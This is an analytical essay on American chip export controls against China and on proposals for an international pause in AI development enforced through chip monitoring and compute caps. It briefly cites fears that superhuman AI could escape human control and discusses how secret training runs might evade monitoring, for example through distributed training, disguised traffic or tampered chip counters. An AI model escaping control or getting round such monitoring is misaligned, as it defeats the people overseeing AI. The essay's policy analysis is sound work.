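Rare earths gave China much more leverage, because it refines about 90% of the world's supply and makes most of the magnets that contain them. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven of these elements and for the magnets, and some carmakers abroad had to stop production lines within two months. That October it announced wider rules, which copied the American claim over foreign products. They would cover goods made in other countries if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and anything for advanced chips would get closer scrutiny.

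Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce at the end of October 2025. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences. In return, the United States suspended for a year a new rule that would have extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. The threat to rare-earth supplies therefore weakened an American control. China risked little export revenue by making the threat, since the trade is tiny, as Fishman's figures on neodymium suggest.

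China also protects the market for its own products. Since the end of 2025, it has required chip factories adding capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. It similarly helped Huawei by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips.

### Chinese AI chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. The difference in computing power is much larger, because Huawei's chips are weaker. Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power.

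Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On paper, Nvidia's current B300 is nearly seven times as powerful as the 950. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has no EUV machines and fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC. American Affairs reports that Huawei has pressed SMIC to use its DUV machines beyond their intended limits, often with low and inconsistent yields. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware, while TSMC needs about three for similar work.

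Memory is an even tighter limit than processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make processors for tens of millions of AI chips a year if it made nothing else. Huawei can't get HBM for anything like that number, and Epoch's estimate of where its memory came from in 2026 shows how it has coped:

| Memory used | Huawei AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
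| Samsung HBM stockpiled by the end of 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The half that have no HBM are suited to only one stage of running a model, processing the user's request. Many of Huawei's earlier chips also contained foreign processors. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, in October 2024 after a processor TSMC had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei product.

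This matches the shortage model from earlier, in which users with a large stock seem unaffected until it runs out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimates, and called that assumption very aggressive. Epoch now thinks Huawei did make that many. It made them largely with stockpiled foreign parts, so the number doesn't show that the controls failed. Epoch expects Huawei to exhaust that stockpile in 2026.

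If Huawei then has to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei that year and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would give it about 100 times Huawei's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China produced would raise Huawei only to about 11% of Nvidia's output.

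The Council on Foreign Relations projected a similar decline for Huawei, from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Huawei can nearly double its production and still fall further behind because Nvidia is growing faster. Other Chinese chipmakers have similar trouble. Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H20 overall but has less than a quarter of the memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*.

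The number of chips China would have without the controls is harder to estimate. Before the controls, Nvidia made 20% to 25% of its data-centre sales in China, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says the company supplied 90% of the country's AI computing. If Chinese companies had bought a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would have received the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about five times what Huawei made. The real shortfall is smaller, because Chinese companies also have other Chinese chips, as well as smuggled and rented ones, and Beijing might have limited imports even without the controls.

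#### Smuggling

In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most were H100s, 140,000 chips would be equivalent to about 280,000 Ascend 950s. That would have been a substantial addition to China's supply but a few per cent of Nvidia's worldwide sales.

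Smugglers usually work through front companies in third countries, as the Soviet bloc did. Some of the chips then go to Chinese data centres that rent them out. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes documents obtained by Bloomberg in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 B300 servers. Moonshot disputes the documents. These servers normally hold eight chips each, so the deal would have covered about 256 chips, very few for a company with Moonshot's ambitions. If the documents are genuine, they suggest that smuggled chips were scarce and that Moonshot badly needed them.

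### Chinese chipmaking machines

Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly since the controls began, and Naura, the largest, now ranks fifth in the world by sales. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share passed 40% for etching and depositing material but was only 18% in lithography, where most of their machines were for older chips or for packaging. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography the most stubborn bottleneck.

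In July 2026 Reuters identified Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, as the maker of China's first immersion DUV machines to enter production (The Straits Times, 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*). Aishengna planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 that ASML delivers in a typical year. The first five are for testing at SMIC and other chipmakers, and outsiders have not seen figures for their speed or accuracy. A predecessor that SMIC began testing in 2025 was comparable to a machine ASML introduced in 2008.

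Aishengna still imports many critical components from Japan, and a new round of controls could cut them off. Delays with domestic versions of these components have limited its output to five machines. For now, Aishengna's machines matter mainly as insurance in case Western governments stop ASML from servicing its own machines already in China.

China is much further from a working EUV machine. It has had a prototype in Shenzhen since early 2025 that produces EUV light but has not made a chip. One Chinese team has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines use about 600. Another team, led by a former ASML employee, converts 3.4% of its laser's energy into usable light, and a commercial machine needs about 5.5%. A working machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors and has to position wafers to within a few nanometres, thousands of times a day.

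Forecasts of when China will have a useful EUV machine differ by about a decade:

| Source | Date |
|---|---|
| Chinese government target | Chips by 2028 |
| People who spoke to Reuters | 2030 is more realistic |
| Langdao Silex, a Chinese start-up with a prototype light source | Commercial within three to five years |
| Outside experts | Probably not within ten years |
| Forecast based on ASML's own history | Late 2030s at commercial scale |

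The start-up's claim and the experts' doubts come from Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. The last row comes from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which predicts no commercial-scale Chinese immersion DUV machines until the mid-2030s. That may be too pessimistic. Chinese engineers already know that EUV works, which ASML had to find out, and they can hire people who have built it and have a government that will pay for failures. But officials and start-ups seeking funds have an incentive to be optimistic, and Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean specialist quoted by Jo, suspects that some of the announcements are meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. A date in the 2030s seems most likely.

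### Chinese AI models

China trails the United States by far less in AI models than in chips. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months between 2023 and 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention in July 2026 for coming close to leading American systems with comparatively little computing power (Yu 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). But it did much worse in a simulated network attack set by the British and American governments.

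Better methods explain only part of this. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that they halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, a company seven months behind still needs more than half the computing the leader used. The Chinese companies must have made up the rest in other ways. They rented chips abroad, and they probably put a larger share of their computing into training, since their American competitors have many more customers to serve.

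Chinese developers also practised distillation, training a model on answers generated by a more capable one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents describes increasingly sophisticated distillation methods and links them to the tighter chip controls (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale to build K3. Distillation is a substitute for computing power, but it requires access to an American company's model.

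In the autumn of 2026, it became harder for Chinese developers to use computing abroad and to distil American models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot and Z.AI, the two companies most affected. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing abroad. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. A new rule on data centres could delay that model until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

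If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. If each release were still as good for its time, the average delay would therefore be only three months, though it would reach six just before each new release. The delay would be longer if the models themselves were weaker, as they might well be with fewer chips.

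These are predictions from unnamed sources, and the companies may adapt. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same week and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. The reports also make it hard to credit the chip controls alone, because the delay at Z.AI began before the data-centre rule took effect and the source attributed it to action by American companies.

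### Did the controls buy time or speed up self-sufficiency?

The argument that the controls delayed China starts with how little computing power it can make for itself. Four years after the first rule, its leading chip designer produces less than 4% as much as Nvidia, and much of that depends on imported parts it can't replace. Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to use American chips, renting them in several countries and allegedly smuggling them, which they probably wouldn't do if Huawei's were good enough. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money. Supporters of the controls can also blame many of the failures on how officials wrote the rules. The first thresholds allowed sales of the H800, HBM exports stayed legal until the end of 2024, and renting chips stayed legal until November 2026.

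If this is right, the controls should have a larger effect from 2027 than they have had so far, because Huawei's stockpile and the rented chips disappear at about the same time. China's share of the world's AI computing should fall, and its companies should release major models less often. The gap with American models should grow, especially for the models that take the most computing to train and run. If the United States relaxed the controls, the gap should shrink again.

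The opposing argument is that the controls helped China build a chip industry much sooner than it otherwise would have. Before the controls, Chinese factories could buy better American machines, so Chinese toolmakers had few demanding customers to learn from. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has made this mistake for decades. When it blocked exports of satellites and their components to China, European companies developed parts free of American controls and advertised them as such. American suppliers lost business, and China carried on with its own rockets. He says limits on computer chips in the 1990s also encouraged China to invest in making them.

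If this view is right, Chinese suppliers will keep gaining ground whatever Washington does next. Morgan Stanley expects them to meet 86% of China's demand for AI chips by 2030, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. Aishengna would get close to its 20 machines in 2027 and build many more after that. Nvidia would not win back its Chinese customers even if it could sell to them freely, and the next American threat to cut off supplies would have less effect than the last. Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips already fits this prediction.

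Lewis's history is weak in places. He says encryption controls were letting foreign companies displace American ones, but the National Research Council found in 1996 that foreign companies had not filled the gap. Satellite parts are also much easier to replace than EUV machines. And China had long wanted its own chip industry. Its main national chip fund dates from 2014 and its Made in China 2025 plan from 2015, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. Still, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10% to 35% in the three years after the first rule, which is hard to explain without the controls.

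The two cases are largely compatible because they concern different machines and years. Where Chinese companies already had workable products, as in etching and deposition, the controls gave them customers and probably sped up their progress. In EUV they had nothing close, and more money and a captive market have not yet produced a chip. AI chips need every step, so the step that develops most slowly limits overall progress. Chinese chip executives seem to agree. In a joint article described by TrendForce, they named design software, silicon wafers and manufacturing equipment, above all EUV, as the areas under the greatest American pressure.

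The controls have therefore probably gained the United States several years in chips, and much less in models. The seven-month lead in models may also owe as much to American money and talent as to the embargo, since American companies were ahead before it began. The controls also use up American leverage, which will be gone when China no longer needs the imports. That may happen fairly soon if Lind and Mastanduno are right about how well Chinese companies absorb technology. The controls make sense if the next three or four years will decide the competition in AI, but they may be a poor choice for a government that expects the rivalry to last for decades, because it could have kept the leverage for a more serious crisis.

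## Whether a pause in AI development could rest on control of chips

American export controls on chips target China. A pause in AI development would also have to bind the United States and anyone else with enough chips. Several groups have proposed a pause that would use the same chokepoint, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make.

### What the proposals would require

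Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wrote the most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that AI far more capable than people would escape human control and could cause extinction. Their treaty would stop anyone from developing such AI, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

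The treaty's main limit is on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap. Even DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been prohibited.

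To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored data centre. Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers to search for chips already sold. Officials would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would check that the chips were running old models and not training forbidden ones.

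The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or undermines the monitoring. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for inspectors to interview them. A council led by the United States and China would run the system. Its members would impose sanctions on countries that cheated and, if these failed, disrupt the forbidden project by other means. The restrictions might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of keeping AI under control.

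*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building more of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could shut down after a set number of operations, or stop working unless its owner regularly renewed its licence. A worldwide registry would record who held each chip, and governments could limit how many the factories made. An expert panel would lower the cap as models reached the same test scores with less compute.

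Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of these mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) starts from the treaty he helped Scher write and asks how governments could lose the ability to impose it. The three works share most of their assumptions, so their agreement adds little evidence that the plan would work.

### How better methods erode the cap

A fixed cap loses its force as training methods improve. Suppose better algorithms and data divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* every year. A model that needs *C* operations today will need *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. It fits under a cap of *K* operations once *C*/*g*ᵗ equals *K*, which happens after

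*t* = ln(*C*/*K*) / ln(*g*) years.

If a model needs 10²⁶ operations and the cap is 10²⁴, *C*/*K* is 100. The cap then keeps the model out of reach for about 4.2 years if *g* is 3, and about 1.1 years if *g* is 60.

Barnett cites estimates of *g* across this whole range. The estimate of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on models released between 2012 and 2023. The 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Scher looked at newer models. For each level of capability, he found the models that had reached it with the least compute and measured how fast the compute required fell. He got 60 by giving each level a subjective weight, and 16 by taking the median. He forecast about 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

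Ho has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, and admits that his answer might vary from day to day. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) got estimates from 2 to 400 by direct comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, but they consider the method quite unreliable. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds only 1.6 when the training data and model size stay the same.

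| Estimate | *g* | Years before a 10²⁶ model fits under a 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6 | 9.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ho's best guess | 10 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 |

Small groups of chips, which the treaty leaves unmonitored, would become more useful at the same rate. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 5 × 10²³ in a year. They could pass the 10²² threshold in about a week, but would need 200 years to train a 10²⁶ model. After five years of progress at *g* = 3, they could train an equally capable model in less than a year.

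Scher and colleagues accept that, at *g* = 3, governments would have to cut the unmonitored allowance threefold every year to keep up. An allowance of sixteen chips would fall to one in two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. This is why they want to restrict research, though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

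A pause would probably lower *g* even without a research ban. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023, which an earlier estimate put at 22,000-fold, but could account for less than a hundredfold at small scales. Much of the rest seems to come from methods, such as the transformer, that help more as training runs grow. Developers who could not train above the cap would miss gains that appear only at larger scales. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts also expects research to slow dramatically in a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere.

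But *g* could also rise. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that AI companies increasingly use their models to develop better ones. The treaty would leave those models running, and interviewing human researchers would not reveal what the models were working on.

*C* is just as uncertain. The treaty allows people to keep using today's models because its supporters think these are not yet catastrophically dangerous. The cap has to stop the first catastrophically dangerous model, and nobody knows how much compute it would take to train one. If it took 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, the cap would last 6.3 years at *g* = 3 and 1.7 years at *g* = 60.

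### Chips that nobody is watching

Governments can find AI training fairly easily when it happens in a single huge building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that need much less communication between chips. These could let a company spread a training run over several sites, or let volunteers pool their computers over the internet. Two hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each cluster small enough to escape monitoring, would cost about $100 million at 2025 prices. Together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year if they lost no time exchanging data.

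Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that the computing power used in decentralized projects is growing about 20-fold a year. It concludes that training a leading model this way is technically feasible, but that the projects' developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade to match the leading companies. That is less reassuring during a pause, when the leading companies would have stopped and a secret project would need only enough computing power to build something dangerous.

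Barnett suggests several responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training creates. He concedes that a competent adversary might disguise this traffic.

Chips that governments have lost track of are a more immediate problem. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but even a small missing share can be a large number of chips. If the 140,000 chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 were all H100s, together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight days. The chips presumably belong to many owners, but anyone who collected 10,000 could perform as many operations in four months. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, much as Huawei stockpiled memory, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

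The plan works best if it starts before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters. The developer also could not prove that it had deleted the model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. OpenAI's finding in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity suggests there may be little time left to start.

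Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option to pause AI development. He thinks five would be almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model. He thinks only four would be easy to reverse, and three of those are political: lobbying by AI companies, refusal of inspections and weak enforcement.

### Monitoring the hardware

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or restricting chips by how close each is to working. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can use such records to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, though it can't by itself show whether the chips are training a model or simulating the climate.

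A treaty would benefit most from chips that count their own operations and stop at a limit, but these are among the least developed. In one design, engineers would scatter about 10,000 tiny licence-checking circuits across each chip, which together would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another would put a security processor in a sealed case between the chip and the outside world. This would be easier to protect, but an attacker who defeated that one processor would control the chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already contain, but Nvidia designed these for debugging, and they would be the easiest to tamper with.

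Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, according to estimates that Ansari cites, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. At Ho's best guess for *g*, the cap would lose its margin after two years, so the early part of a pause would depend on people inspecting data centres in person, as Scher and colleagues plan for.

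Ansari sensibly argues that the chips need not be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect attempts to tamper with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency works to the same standard. Barnett suggests that if rival governments still did not trust the monitoring, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. That would be much simpler to verify, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

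### How the plan compares with earlier controls

AI chips are one of the best chokepoints anyone has tried to close, measured by how few companies control them. Far more companies made CFCs. But DuPont could survive without CFCs and expected to sell a replacement. Nvidia has nothing comparable to sell if companies stop training larger models, though it could still supply chips for running existing ones. Governments could pay chipmakers to accept limits, as the ozone fund paid Chinese and Indian factories to close, but the cost would be far higher.

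Enriched uranium is the closest precedent for how easily AI training could be detected. A data centre with 100,000 chips is about as hard to hide as the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, but better algorithms could make AI training small enough to hide, as the centrifuge did for enrichment. Inspectors would also have to catch violations faster than they have in the past. Illegal production of CFC-11 went on for about five years before scientists exposed it, and the ozone layer could absorb the damage. A forbidden training run might take four months, and a single run could do the harm the pause was meant to prevent.

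The plan's greatest weakness is that better algorithms can substitute for chips, and thousands of people already work on them. The treaty would have to stop that research in every country for years. The recombinant DNA pause needed only a few laboratories to hold off for seven months, and the treaty against biological weapons did not stop Soviet research.

Waiting would require large sacrifices, although the treaty is meant to reduce them. People could go on using existing models, and a company that stopped would know that its rivals had stopped too, an assurance OpenAI lacked in 2026. But AI companies, unlike the mirror-life researchers, would be giving up products they expect to sell next year. The United States would also give up its lead. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

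No part of the plan can work unless the United States and China consent. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, and nearly 1,400 AI company employees asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Leicht and Singer report that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and that President Trump was not interested. The two writers think China's position could change if its companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

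Trump and Xi agreed later that month to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But they remained far apart on regulation that week, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Letting foreign inspectors into data centres would go much further than either agreement.

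Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries would not need to trust each other if a pact had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in the START treaties when they accepted intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites. But those inspectors counted missiles, which is easier than checking what a chip is computing.

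In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten to throttle trade unless China agrees to mutual limits. Trade bans helped bring South Korea into the ozone treaty, but the United States already denies China its best chips and chipmaking machines, so it has less left to threaten with. An offer to restore some sales might be more persuasive.

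### Has anyone ever said no to a technology like this?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that a pause isn't realistic. He compares AI to other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and printing, which spread through the whole economy and lead to many further inventions. The Ottoman Empire went without a printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave in.

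Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replies that a technology can spread in the long run and still arrive much later in some places. The Ottoman delay lasted nearly three centuries, and a far shorter one might be enough to make AI safer. He also thinks Suleyman compares AI to the wrong technologies. Individual tinkerers developed electricity and the telephone, whereas a handful of very rich companies are developing advanced AI, amid rivalry between two governments. Restraining a technology means dealing with whoever is building it, so Harrison looks for technologies that had similar developers and raised similar fears, including nuclear weapons, nuclear power, CFCs and genetically modified crops.

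Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and has taken part in AI protests, so his estimates of what protesters achieved are rough. His point about comparison classes is still good, and it is stronger for a plan based on chips. Nobody could have stopped electricity by withholding an input, because any decent workshop could make a generator from magnets and copper wire. Advanced chips are more like enriched uranium, which an ordinary workshop can't make.

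Suleyman's objection still partly holds. Many people have a reason to evade controls on a technology that is useful to every industry, whereas very few have ever wanted weapons-grade uranium. Of the cases Harrison lists, CFCs come closest to a worldwide halt of a profitable product, but their makers had substitutes. The geoengineering tests he describes were small university projects with no customers. Harrison himself suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still led the field.

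### Would progress catch up after a pause?

Some people who worry about AI oppose a pause because of overhang, progress that becomes possible during a pause and could arrive all at once when it ends. If governments stopped large training runs for five years while the available computing power doubled every year, developers could use 32 times as much on the first day after the pause as when it began. Safety researchers might then have less time to study each new generation of models than if nobody had paused.

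In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases of overhang, in which an outside cause interrupted a clear trend and rapid growth followed because an important input had improved in the meantime.

His closest example is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Jet engines had improved during the gap, and once someone used one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it stalled again before reaching the pre-war trend. Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their pause had a technical cause, since the next generation needed three changes at once. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, and Americans drank less after the ban than before it.

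Heninger offers some explanations, which he calls speculative. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, and the rules on recombinant DNA stayed stricter after the 1974 pause than before. Investors and talented people leave a field once governments have stopped it. The input may also improve more slowly when it loses a major customer. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is a large part of the market for advanced chips.

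Heninger's search of several hundred graphs is weaker evidence against an overhang than its size suggests, because only a technology that outsiders stopped and later released could have shown one, and most technologies have never been through that. The MIRI treaty would also create better conditions for an overhang than most bans, because companies could keep running existing models and so would still be buying chips and paying for better ones. Heninger still considers an overhang plausible, but not the most likely result.

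A pause that expired on a fixed date would lift all its restrictions at once. Governments could instead raise the cap in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and wait for safety tests after each, but only if the monitoring still worked and nobody had already broken the pause. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving the chips in place would let a country that abandoned the treaty move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would also lose today's AI.

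### Is the window still open?

Barnett believes that governments could still impose a pause, but may not be able to for much longer. He argues that nobody will be able to tell in advance when it will be too late, so governments should prepare now. Scher and colleagues say their treaty would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but admit that the political will to do so does not exist.

Critics think a long pause would require oppressive powers. In AI Impacts' essay on muddling along, Heninger quotes Nora Belrose, who fears that a government strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban would greatly increase the risk of "permanent tyranny". Matthew Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would eventually need a worldwide police state, though ordinary institutions might sustain a pause for 50 years. Heninger replies that regulators stalled nuclear power without such powers. AI regulators would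 also need to deal with only a few chip suppliers.

This dispute depends largely on what happens to *g* during a pause. If it stayed at 10, a single H100 could, after three and a half years, train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ model within a year. Governments would have to police individual chips, and the critics would be right. If *g* fell to 1.6, reaching that point would take 17 years, and ordinary regulation might be enough for most of that time. The plan would therefore depend on the research restrictions, which have less precedent than any other part of it.

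Other critics think the world needs advanced AI. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he thinks that without AI, people will more likely than not be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century. He accepts that short, carefully designed pauses could help. Heninger finds this forecast for a world without AI far too gloomy, because none of the dangers Alexander lists seems to him nearly that likely to ruin the world. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects to the chip controls themselves, and blames them partly on the belief that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will win.

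Barnett's immediate recommendations are much milder than a pause. He wants governments to track chips, fund research on monitoring, exchange information with rivals and keep chip production concentrated. He also wants chipmakers to sell less to small buyers, who could instead rent computing power from large data centres that are easy to monitor. Current American policy works against some of this, because Chinese companies that can neither buy American chips nor rent them abroad are likely to rely more on smuggled or Chinese chips, which outsiders would find harder to track.
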